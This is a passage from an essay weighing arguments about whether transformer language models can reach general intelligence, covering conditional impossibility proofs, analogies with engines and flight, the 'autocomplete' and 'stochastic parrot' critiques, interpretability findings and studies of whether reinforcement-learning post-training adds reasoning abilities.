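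Guerzhoy's main finding is that surprisingly many of these arguments are about learnability. LeCun argues that language models lack world models, internal representations of how things are and how they change. Guerzhoy thinks the issue there is whether a network can learn such a representation from text, since a large enough network could presumably contain one. He says the same of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's argument that these systems can't reason about interventions, and of Bender and Koller's prediction about arithmetic.

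This finding depends partly on how Guerzhoy classifies arguments. When someone says that language models don't contain a certain mechanism, he by default counts it as a claim about learning, because "universal approximation" theorems suggest that neural networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms. That default is sensible, but the theorems allow the network to be as large as the task requires. They don't establish what a transformer of fixed size can do as its inputs get longer, so some arguments about representation should be answered as arguments about representation.

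Still, if he is even roughly right, the two sides often argue about different questions. A proof that some transformer could simulate any computer would not answer LeCun, who doubts that training on text would ever produce the right transformer.

### Proofs that depend on a conjecture

According to Guerzhoy, even the arguments that can be stated precisely are far from proof. Usually, either cognitive science isn't developed enough to supply the premises, or the relevant theorems concern the worst cases of a problem while the claim concerns typical ones. Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey lists 44 impossibility claims relevant to AI and marks which have proofs. Turing's and Gödel's results are proved, others are proved only under strict assumptions, and the thesis that advanced AI is unexplainable has no proof. None of the 44 is meant to show that AGI is impossible, because the survey assumes that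 intelligent, goal-achieving behavior is computable.

Many results fall between a proof and a hunch. They have the form "if conjecture C is true, then no fast method exists for problem X". Computer scientists rely on them because, as *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) explains, proving such results for computers in general without assuming a conjecture is far beyond current techniques. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues' theorem about learning human-like cognition is conditional in this way.

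The reliability of such results came into question in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted one of the most widely used conjectures. It concerned 3-SAT, a version of SAT in which the formula is a list of conditions that each involve at most three variables. With n variables there are 2ⁿ ways to assign true and false, and a program can try them all. Better algorithms had reduced the exponent to a fraction of n. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this fraction can't shrink indefinitely: for some ε greater than zero, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(εn) steps. This conjecture is called the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), and hundreds of studies in computer science and biology rely on it, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026).

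*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) presents new algorithms that take 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps, where O hides a constant factor. The exponent divided by n tends to zero, so for every positive ε the running time is eventually less than 2^(εn), and ETH is false. Paturi told AFP that his first reaction was surprise. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis publicly, "felt vindicated".

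At least one accepted impossibility result was then reversed. Cluster Editing is the task of turning a network into separate, fully linked groups by adding or removing at most k links. Two researchers had conjectured that an algorithm could do this in time that grows more slowly than exponentially in k, and others had "refuted" the conjecture, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) now gives such an algorithm.

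Brunner and colleagues show that many of the old results still hold, with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent, under a weaker conjecture from 1990 that the new algorithms don't contradict. Some of the affected results are about transformers. Computing attention directly means comparing every position with every other, and theorists had used a stronger version of ETH, now also refuted, to argue that in many settings no method could be much faster. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) points out that those proofs go through an intermediate problem about pairs of vectors, so their conclusions still hold if that problem is as hard as people think.

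The refutation also showed that something most of the field took to be impossible in principle is possible, but so far it hasn't helped anyone solve a real formula faster. Ignoring the constant factor, the new exponent is still n/2 when a formula has n = 2^256 variables, which is roughly one variable for every thousand atoms in the observable universe. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm in the family it studies would gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables.

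### Who has to prove what

A proof that no system in S achieves G has to cover every system in S, including those with designs and training methods that nobody has thought of. One working example would be enough to prove the opposite, that at least one system does. Guerzhoy expects that if anyone ever builds a human-level language system, they will do so before anyone formally proves it possible.

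Skeptics may not be the only ones with something to prove. Richard Whately argued in 1828 that an existing position stands until someone gives a sufficient reason against it, so the burden of proof lies on whoever disputes it. This rule is hard to apply here because both sides think theirs is the existing position. Skeptics point out that no machine has ever had general intelligence by their standard, and optimists point out that no known law forbids such a machine.

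In a 2007 paper on the burden of proof in argumentation, Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, who study reasoning, distinguished courts from ordinary inquiry. A court has to reach a verdict, so it needs a rule for who loses when the evidence is weak. In ordinary inquiry, people can simply become more or less confident, and there may be no threshold of confidence that anyone has to reach. By the same reasoning, people who claim that transformers can reach general intelligence and people who claim they cannot each need an argument for their own claim, and anyone may decline to make either one. Those who have to act, such as investors and regulators, do need a threshold, but it should depend on how much a mistake would harm them.

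Even if every impossibility argument in the following sections fails, that won't show that transformers can reach AGI. Nobody had managed to prove ETH in a quarter of a century, but it took an algorithm to refute it.

Optimists can point to the human brain, a physical object with general intelligence, as proof that physics permits such objects. This defeats any impossibility argument whose premises are equally true of neurons. But concluding that computers could have general intelligence requires a further premise, that a computer could reproduce what the brain does. Penrose denies this, as do Landgrebe and Smith. Extending the conclusion to transformers requires yet another premise, because brains are wired differently, keep learning throughout life, and have a body and a long evolutionary history.

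Guerzhoy uses the same example against claims of intractability. Such claims usually assume that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. Suppose this conjecture implies that producing a creature with human-level language is intractable. Physical processes produced such creatures on Earth, so either the conjecture is false or something exponentially unlikely happened. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt the conjecture.

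The fact that evolution produced general intelligence does not by itself refute a claim that the problem is intractable. Intractability describes how the required resources grow as a problem gets larger, and evolution solved the problem at one size, with a planet and billions of years to work with. A task can be intractable in general and still feasible at the size that matters. Anyone who claims intractability therefore has to say at what size the required resources become prohibitive, and explain why evolution succeeded.

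Skeptics can fairly reply, as Fodor did, that showing something is possible in principle accomplishes little. Maudlin's look-up table is possible in principle, and so is a random number generator that prints the right weights on its first try. If "transformers can reach AGI" meant only that it is possible in this sense, it would give us no reason to expect anything from the next model or the hundredth.

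The reply is fair, but a skeptic who relies on it has changed the claim. R now means the resources people could actually assemble, and the conclusion is that AGI is out of reach with those resources. Evidence for this can be ordinary and incomplete, such as a long record of failures despite serious effort, and it weakens when the failures stop or the resources grow. Someone also has to estimate how much data or computation a human-level system would require and compare that with what is available. Few of the arguments in Guerzhoy's collection include such a comparison.

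## Comparisons with engines

People on both sides of this dispute compare language models with engines and aircraft. Such a comparison proves nothing by itself, because two things can be alike in one respect and different in another. But a good one includes a reason for its conclusion, and we can check whether that reason also holds for transformers.

### Jet fuel and the moon

In *Will scaling work?* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic. The Skeptic argues that language models had by then read the equivalent of 20,000 years of human input and still reasoned poorly, so two billion years' worth might not be enough either. The Skeptic adds that giving an airplane more jet fuel won't get it to the moon.

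That is true of airplanes because jet engines need air. The air supplies oxygen to burn the fuel and makes up most of the gas that the engine pushes out behind it. NASA explains that a rocket works in space because it carries its own oxidizer, and that a turbine engine doesn't work there. Giving a jet more fuel doesn't help, because the fuel brings no oxygen with it. In 1977 a modified Soviet MiG-25 set the altitude record for jets at a little under 38 kilometers, about one ten-thousandth of the way to the moon.

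Anyone making an equally good argument about transformers would have to name whatever corresponds to the oxygen. The Skeptic's candidate is insight. A child who learns that the sun is at the center of the solar system sees the night sky differently at once, whereas gradient descent changes a model in many tiny steps and requires many examples of an idea in different contexts. LeCun would probably name world models, and Marcus symbolic planning. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a 2026 essay, suggests weights that keep changing after deployment.

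To show that transformers cannot reach general intelligence, an argument needs to identify only one thing that every transformer lacks and general intelligence requires, so it doesn't matter that the proposed candidates differ. An onboard oxygen supply meets both conditions in the case of jets and the moon, because jet engines take their oxygen from the air and there is no air in space. Each candidate for transformers needs its own evidence that it meets both conditions.

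Much of the Skeptic's evidence consisted of low test scores instead. GPT-4 had solved 1.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, and Claude 2 had solved 4.8%. Such scores show how high the airplane has flown so far, but not why it has to stop there. Programming is now one of the things language models do best.

The Believer asks why a limit that is hard to overcome should lie exactly between mediocre and advanced reasoning, when the models had already passed everything below it. Jets have an altitude limit because the air thins as they climb and their engines lose thrust. A skeptic who can't name what the models lack can't say where a limit would be, though there may still be one.

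The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used a similar image in the 1960s. Two AI researchers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus objected that, by this standard, the first person to climb a tree had made progress toward a flight to the moon. His objection is a fair warning to anyone who extrapolates from rising benchmark scores, because past gains don't show whether the method can reach general intelligence.

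Dreyfus also tried to name what digital computers lacked. He observed that a good chess player "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board before calculating anything, and argued that a program that could only count out possible moves would have too many to examine. He was right about human players, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching as many as 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus's argument would have worked only if zeroing in were the only way to play chess well.

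### The engine and the car

A car engine can't take anyone anywhere by itself, however powerful it is, because it has no wheels. That doesn't mean a car built around it will fail. A language model might likewise be one part of a general system without being a general system itself. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* repeats a similar comparison by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which the model is a computer's processor and its context is the working memory.

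Optimists can accept all this without giving up much of their position. The dispute is then about which other parts a language model needs. File storage, web search and a way to run code already exist, just as wheels existed before car engines, so a model that lacks only these can be given them. But if it lacks something that nobody knows how to build, proposing to add the other parts does little to explain how to reach general intelligence.

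It also matters how much the engine contributes, because a success may be due to an added part. One way to find out is to keep the tools and notes, substitute a weaker model, and measure how far performance falls. Researchers can then restore the original model and remove the tools to compare. If most of the ability disappears with the original model, it would be odd to credit the success to the file system.

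### Wings that don't flap

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also uses airplanes to argue for optimism. Engineers achieved flight with powerful engines and large fixed wings, without having to copy the flapping of birds. The essay applies this to memory. People learn by changing their brains, but a model with a long context, good retrieval and well-kept notes might not need to change its weights.

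The comparison rebuts the assumption that a machine must do a thing the way an animal does it, but it can't show that a particular substitute will work. Airplanes don't flap their wings but still need lift, and people could tell which features of a bird were optional only after they understood lift. Nobody is sure yet which features of memory are optional. The essay itself expresses doubt that notes will be enough, partly because learning from context may only recombine concepts that the model already has.

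### Carnot's limit

The study of engines has produced one impossibility result that has held for two centuries. In *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* (1824), the French engineer Sadi Carnot noted that people were trying to improve steam engines "almost by chance". He asked whether the improvements could go on forever or faced a limit that no one could pass "by any means whatever". To answer, he wanted principles that would hold for "all imaginable heat-engines", including ones that ran on air, alcohol or mercury vapor.

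A heat engine takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and releases the rest to something colder. Its efficiency is the work it does divided by the heat it takes in. University of Illinois' *Maximum Efficiency of a Heat Engine* gives the limit in its modern form:

maximum efficiency = 1 − Tc/Th

Tc and Th are the temperatures of the cold and hot bodies in kelvins, measured from absolute zero. For a boiler at 600 K and surroundings at 300 K, the limit is 1 − 300/600, or 50%, so at least half of the heat is wasted.

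The proof starts with the assumption that an engine between these two temperatures beats the limit and reaches, say, 60% efficiency. The engine takes 1,000 joules from the hot body, does 600 joules of work and releases 400 joules to the cold body. All that work can drive an ideal 50% engine backwards, as a refrigerator, which draws 600 joules of heat from the cold body and delivers 1,200 to the hot one. Together, the two machines move 200 joules from the cold body to the hot body with nothing else driving the flow. The second law of thermodynamics forbids this, so the 60% engine can't exist.

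The proof does not depend on what is inside the engine. *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025) likewise states that the ratio of work to heat depends only on the two temperatures, whatever substance does the work. According to lecture notes from the University of Virginia, "no amount of machine design" will improve on this ratio, and its low values shocked nineteenth-century engineers.

Carnot's argument works because it covers a defined class of machines, limits a measurable quantity, and rests on a law of physics that applies even to engines nobody has invented. Carnot wrongly thought of heat as a fluid that engines pass along without using up, but the second law supports the theorem without that idea.

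Carnot's theorem doesn't apply to a fuel cell, which turns chemical energy into electricity without first making heat. Where the theorem does apply, it limits an engine's efficiency, not the total work the engine can do. An engine that wastes half its heat can still pull a heavy train if it is big enough. Similarly, a proof that transformers must learn less efficiently than people would not show that transformers can't learn what people know.

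Patel's Believer draws a different lesson from the steam engine. People built it about a century before they fully understood thermodynamics, so nobody needs a theory of intelligence before building an intelligent machine. The Believer is right that a theory isn't required, but Carnot's limit applied to the early engines before anyone knew of it, so the lack of a known limit on transformers is weak evidence that there isn't one.

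### Newcomb on flight

Simon Newcomb, an eminent American astronomer, thought he had a similarly strong case against the flying machine. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), he concluded that carrying even one man would require a new metal or a new force. He went further in a second essay, which he reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, declaring it about as certain as a physical fact can be that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" would carry people long distances through the air. Todayinsci, a website on the history of science, dates that essay to October 22, 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew.

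Newcomb's main argument was that flying machines have more trouble lifting themselves as they get larger. Doubling every dimension of a machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives its wings only four times the area, so each square meter of wing has to hold up twice the weight. A watchmaker might build a flyer that carries a button, but a large enough version of it could not lift itself. Newcomb pointed to the condor, which weighs much less than a man and reportedly has trouble taking off after a large meal.

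The arithmetic is correct, and aircraft designers still have to reckon with it. But Alexander Graham Bell saw that an inventor doesn't have to enlarge the same design. Newcomb granted this and wrote that his law covered only machines "on the same model throughout", yet his conclusion covered every possible combination of known parts. Someone who argues that today's training recipe won't produce AGI when enlarged, and concludes that no transformer will, is likewise generalizing from one way of building transformers to all of them.

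Newcomb also left out the gasoline engine, which already powered cars. He considered steel, cloth and wire driven by steam or electricity, while the Wrights built a frame of wood and cloth and drove it with a gasoline engine. His claim was therefore false when he made it, and refuting it took no new metal or force. He had also worried that a pilot could never land, because a machine that slows down begins to fall. Modern airplanes land while still moving fast, then roll to a stop.

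In fairness to Newcomb, he had spoken of long distances, and the first flight covered 120 feet. In 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted his verdict beside a much better counterexample, the flight in its title. Newcomb was also right about two things that optimists tend to get wrong. Birds don't prove that people can build flying machines, because a bird has muscles and nerves that no engineer could make and doesn't have to carry a passenger. And "we have seen many wonders, so nothing is impossible" is a bad argument, because squaring the circle is impossible, as he pointed out, and mathematicians have proved it.

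Newcomb's argument differs from Carnot's mainly in that it covers only known materials. Such an argument can be good evidence about what the next few attempts will achieve, but someone can overturn it by combining familiar parts in a way its author didn't consider. Most arguments from the failures of current language models are of this kind.

### Fuel that changes the engine

All these comparisons are weak in one respect. An engine's design determines what it does, and the fuel only supplies energy. A jet that has burned a million liters of kerosene is still the same jet, apart from some wear. Training data, however, changes a network's weights, which largely determine what the network computes. Training a transformer on different data therefore produces, for practical purposes, a different machine. The same kind of layers can write French or, in the small block-pushing system LeWorldModel,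 predict how a scene will change.

A skeptic can correctly reply that training only selects among the machines the architecture allows, using only the information in the data. No training will make a single-layer perceptron compute XOR, and a transformer trained only on random digits won't know French, whatever its size. The training method may impose a further limit, as Patel's Skeptic suspects gradient descent does. A comparison with engines can't establish whether any of these limits would keep transformers below human ability, because that depends on facts about transformers.

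Brains offer a closer comparison. Patel's Believer cites the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who found that the human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain of its mass. Rodent brains scale much worse, with the larger ones having far fewer neurons than their mass would suggest. The Believer infers that primates happened to evolve a design that scales well, and that the failings of chimpanzee reasoning were not a fundamental limit on primate brains, since a brain about three times the size, with some adjustment, overcame them. This shows that a large difference in ability can accompany a fairly small difference in size, but not that size alone caused it, because human and chimpanzee brains have evolved separately for millions of years and we can learn little from a neuron count about how the neurons connect.

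### If AGI needs a new kind of engine

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) argues that even if the skeptics are right that AGI needs a new paradigm, meaning a new basic approach, it doesn't follow that AGI is far away, as many people conclude. He asks how new the paradigm would have to be. LeCun expects to stay within deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, while Marcus wants to combine it with something else.

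To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb according to which something that has lasted t years will last about t more. One way to derive it is to assume that the present is a random moment in the current paradigm's total life. The chance that the paradigm ends within the next x years is then x/(t + x). That equals one half when x = t, and one quarter when x = t/3. He dates transformers to 2017 and modern deep learning to 2010, which gives these waiting times for an advance of the same size:

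| Last advance of this size | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander gives the 25% and 50% figures and stresses the short waits. He says that even people who think AGI needs another breakthrough should allow a 25% chance that the breakthrough comes within three to five years. The same formula also gives the last column's 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for another advance as big as the transformer, or more than 48 years for one as big as deep learning.

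Alexander expects progress to be faster than even these figures imply, because the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and AI systems will increasingly help them. He may be right, but the formula uses nothing known about the field except the age of the last advance. His own list of landmarks has a gap of 43 years between the multilayer perceptron in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. The estimate is also for any advance as important as the transformer, which might not be the one that AGI requires. If there is an even chance that the next such advance is the right one, the 25% falls to about one in eight.

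A new engine would also take time to put to full use. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Alexander replies that developers spent most of that time building up computing power, which they now have, so they could scale up a new design quickly. He expects that if scaling stalled, the laboratories would spend a few months trying proposals they already had and then continue. This assumes that one of those proposals is right and that it works well with existing chips and data. Language models could start from internet text that people had written for other reasons. A system that learns by acting in the world might need experience that nobody has collected, and existing data might help it as little as decades of building runways helped moon rockets.

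In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, part of an earlier exchange with Alexander, Marcus answered the title question with "Probably so." That view is reasonable, and it is compatible with AGI arriving soon, late or never. It also leaves open how much of the old engine the new one would contain. LeCun's alternative to language models, for example, contains transformers.

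## "Autocomplete": what training on next-token prediction implies

The most familiar argument that language models cannot become AGI starts from how developers train them:

1. Developers trained the model to predict the next token.
2. So predicting tokens is all the model does.
3. So it cannot reason, plan or surpass the people whose text it learned from.

People who call ChatGPT "autocomplete" usually have an argument like this in mind. Its starting point is true of pretraining but leaves out post-training, and its two conclusions need further premises.

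### What an n-gram model can't do

Much of the argument's appeal comes from older n-gram models, for which it is sound. These models use only the last n − 1 tokens and predict the next one by counting. To continue "The day after Monday is", a 3-gram model counts which tokens follow "Monday is" in its training text. If "Monday is" occurs 200 times and "Tuesday" follows it 10 times, the model gives "Tuesday" a probability of 10/200, or 5%. It makes the same prediction for "The day before Monday is", because "before" and "after" both lie outside its two-token window.

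A larger n fixes that sentence, but no fixed n is enough for addition. Suppose each character is a token, and a 6-gram model, which predicts each character from the previous five, gets the prompts "71111+11111=" and "81111+11111=". The answers begin with 8 and 9. Both prompts end in "1111=", so the model assigns the same probabilities to the first digit of each answer and can't favor the right one both times. Writing out intermediate steps doesn't help, because the digit that differs is already outside the five-character window and stays there as the model writes. A model with a 1,000-character window fails in the same way on 1,000-digit numbers. This impossibility result holds for every n-gram model with a fixed n, however much text it has counted.

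Like an n-gram model, a transformer has a limited context, so it can't add numbers too long to fit. But a context of a million tokens has room for any sum a person is likely to want. More importantly, an n-gram model keeps separate counts for each sequence, so what it has learned about 345 + 278 doesn't help it with 346 + 278. A transformer applies the same weights to every input, so it can in principle use one procedure for sums that weren't in its training data.

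### Stochastic parrots

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known description of language models as mere text machines. It calls a language model a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using information about how those forms tend to combine "but without any reference to meaning". The paper acknowledges that transformers differ from n-gram models and produce text that seems coherent over whole paragraphs, but it argues that this coherence depends on the reader. People who talk to each other have intentions and keep track of what the other person believes. The paper argues that a model's text has no intent behind it, because its training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and that readers supply the meaning out of habit.

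The "stochastic parrot" argument is mainly about meaning, like Bender and Koller's, and doesn't by itself show a limit on what a model can do. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) points out that it also differs from the "autocomplete" claim. Parrots mimic sounds and don't predict words, and a mechanism that predicts words could in principle be sensitive to what they mean.

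Bender has since also made a claim about performance. She said in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*. Taken literally, this is false. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right one time in a thousand. Models from 2025 were already right hundreds of times more often. Bender may mean instead that pretraining rewards likely text whether or not it is true. That is a fair description of pretraining, but developers now also train models on whether their answers are correct.

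### Objective, task and mechanism

"It predicts the next token" can describe a language model's training objective, its task or its mechanism. The objective is what training rewards. The task is what the model does for its user, such as fixing a program. The mechanism is the calculation that the trained weights carry out. The premise of the autocomplete argument is about the objective, but its conclusions are about the task and the mechanism.

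Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that dismissing a language model as a next-token predictor confuses levels. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a math problem isn't thinking about either. He also draws a closer comparison with predictive coding, a theory in which the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input and adjusting its connections when it is wrong. Knowing that tigers pounce, for example, helps it predict what a tiger will do. The comparison shows that a system trained to predict can contain more than crude guesswork, but not what any particular language model has learned. Brains also learn by acting, which pretraining leaves out.

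Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a system lacks an ability because a simpler description of the system doesn't mention it. A piano can be described as a set of hammers striking strings, but it still produces harmony. To make the autocomplete argument valid, one would have to show that next-token prediction cannot produce the ability in question.

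Millière and Buckner nevertheless take seriously one worry behind the slogan, that a language model might be recalling answers when it appears to reason. Neural networks can memorize millions of examples with random labels, where there is no rule to learn. Millière and Buckner treat recall as the default explanation unless evidence rules it out.

Some of that evidence comes from very small transformers that Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained on clock arithmetic in 2022. On a clock with 97 hours, for example, 90 + 10 = 3. A network that saw part of the table of sums soon memorized it and did badly on the rest. After far more training on the same sums, it got nearly all the unseen ones right. Researchers who later analyzed a similar network found that it added numbers by rotating around a circle. The training objective was the same throughout, but the network met it first by memorizing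 and later by calculating, so we can't tell from the objective which of the two a model is doing.

### Looking inside a large model

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a study of how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. They built a second, more readable network that approximates the model's calculations. This network breaks the model's activity into patterns called features, each of which responds to something recognizable, such as a particular word. The researchers then changed some of these features in the original model to see whether its output changed as expected.

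Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The features for "rabbit" were active before it wrote any of that line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". So the model planned the rhyme several words ahead and wrote the line to reach it, although it produces only one token at a time.

Alexander describes another Anthropic experiment, in which Claude had to predict where the line breaks fall in a page of text. This is plain next-token prediction, but it requires Claude to track how many characters the current line contains and compare that with the usual line length. According to Alexander, the model represents each of these quantities as a position on a helix-like curve in six dimensions and compares them by rotating the curves. This calculation has several steps and is very different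 from looking up which token usually follows the last one.

Both experiments have limits. The researchers chose the cases, the readable network only approximates the model, and Anthropic reported that its tracing method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Planning a rhyme is also much simpler than planning a research project. Still, one good example of planning is enough to refute the claim that next-token training *cannot* produce it.

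*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) also gives evidence that the training objective can keep a model from learning a task. In its test puzzle, several paths lead outward from a central point, and the model has to list the points on the path that ends at a given goal. Only the first step is hard, because it requires looking ahead to see which path reaches the goal. In ordinary training, the model's input includes the correct steps so far, so it can get every later step right by naming the next connected point. It learns that shortcut and never learns to choose the path. With five paths, it picks the right one about a fifth of the time.

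The paper attributes the failure to the training and not the transformer, since the same kind of network could learn the puzzle when it had to produce the path without seeing the correct earlier steps. This gives some support to claim (b), that no transformer trained only to predict text will become AGI, but doesn't prove it, because a next-token predictor can also solve the puzzle by writing the path backwards from the goal, where no step requires a choice.

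### How post-training changes the objective

In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, published in The Argument, Kelsey Piper shows what pretraining alone produces. She gave the prompt "who was the president in 1880" to base GPT-2, which has had no post-training, and it continued the sentence with invented details about a president who resigned under fire. In ordinary text, a fragment like that often continues as a longer sentence instead of being followed by an answer. Chat models answer because developers have trained them further.

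In one common method, people rank several responses to the same prompt, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model to score well with that network. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, give the usual objective, which can be written as

average of r(x, y) − c · KL(new model ‖ original model)

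Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x. KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and the constant c sets the size of the penalty for that change.

A reader objected to Piper that language models remain next-token predictors at every stage, and that further training only shifts the predictions. The reader is right that the model still outputs a probability for each token. But after reinforcement learning, those probabilities no longer estimate what comes next in any existing text. Training has adjusted them so that what the model writes earns more reward, and "prediction" is an odd word for that. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the change to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started redesigning it for children.

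Piper's demonstration exaggerates the effect of post-training, because GPT-2 is also small and old. A large base model will often answer a question if the prompt begins with a few questions and their answers. Piper writes that almost all the intelligent behavior comes from post-training, while the reader holds that almost all the information is already in the base model.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

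Researchers have tested this mostly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can give an answer 1 point if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. A widely used algorithm called GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times and compares every attempt with the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Such training may therefore only strengthen what a model could already do occasionally.

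Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested the suspicion with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. An invented example with two problems shows why k matters:

| Model | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 2% | 6% | 96% |
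| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made this model far more reliable, but it can no longer solve B.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in model after model. The trained versions solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on six AIME problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one valid solution for five of them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar crossover from an experiment that cost about three dollars. Reinforcement learning raised the first-attempt score of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 percentage points, but the base model solved more problems when each model had 64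 attempts.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found a clear exception. They trained a transformer from scratch on an artificial language of rewriting rules, so they knew exactly what pretraining had contained. The model then had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens, which is too few to solve the harder problems by applying one rule at a time. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each.

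After reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final symbol in the proper format, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", it could rewrite "bae" as "a" in one step, which no pretraining example had done. It practiced mostly on easier problems, where some attempts succeeded, and the shortcuts it learned there carried over to levels it had never practiced. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits.

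Other experiments disagree about how much a model must already know before reinforcement learning can teach it to combine skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) found no such gain unless the model had already seen examples of combining skills. Once it had seen a few two-part examples, reinforcement learning improved its performance on problems with three to five parts.

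The kind of reward also affects whether a model can learn a rare behavior. Clay and colleagues tried to teach models a particular movie quotation by rewarding only complete matches. A model that already produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time succeeded after a delay, but a smaller one that started at about 0.5% never did. Rewarding partial matches made it possible to teach behavior that a model almost never showed at first. These are toy tasks, and giving sensible partial credit for an unfinished proof is much harder than counting wrong letters.

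Two larger gains come with qualifications. *KARL* (2026) trained a model to carry out multi-step tasks as an agent, and its best score in two attempts beat the base model's best in sixteen. But sixteen attempts may be too few to show what a base model can do. Cai and colleagues raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. But they also gave the models a few worked solutions from a teacher, so the gain can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. Yue and colleagues had found that learning from a stronger model's solutions can add abilities.

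Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a base model could in principle write any text that fits in its context, including a perfect proof. In that sense, reinforcement learning adds no new outputs. Ordinary reinforcement learning works well when the base model has a one in a hundred chance of writing a correct answer, but fails when the chance is one in 10^30, unless partial credit, easier problems or a teacher helps it make progress. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves a related result, that in the worst case a large improvement on the base model may require exponentially many scored answers.

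Neither side of this dispute gives the autocomplete argument much support. If reinforcement learning adds abilities, then predicting text isn't the only thing that shapes the models people use. If it mostly doesn't, as Yue and colleagues argue, then the base models had already learned to solve competition problems by valid reasoning before reinforcement learning began.

### Whether imitation stops at human level

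A stronger version of the argument is that even if models can reason, imitation can't make them more capable than the people they imitate. A perfect imitator of human writing would write what people write, including the mistakes.

Even if a model trained to imitate people can't surpass them, that isn't an argument against AGI under most definitions, which only require a system to match people. The limit matters for definitions such as OpenAI's, which require a system to outperform people. It would also matter if imitation stopped at the level of the average writer on the internet, who is not an expert in most things.

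The usual reply is that predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of doctors recording cases of a new disease they don't understand. A doctor can write down that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever, but to predict "fever" reliably, a model would need something like a theory of the disease. Arithmetic is a cleaner example. Anyone can multiply 89 by 97 and write "8633 = 89 × 97", but a model that has read only "8633 =" has to find the factors to predict the rest.

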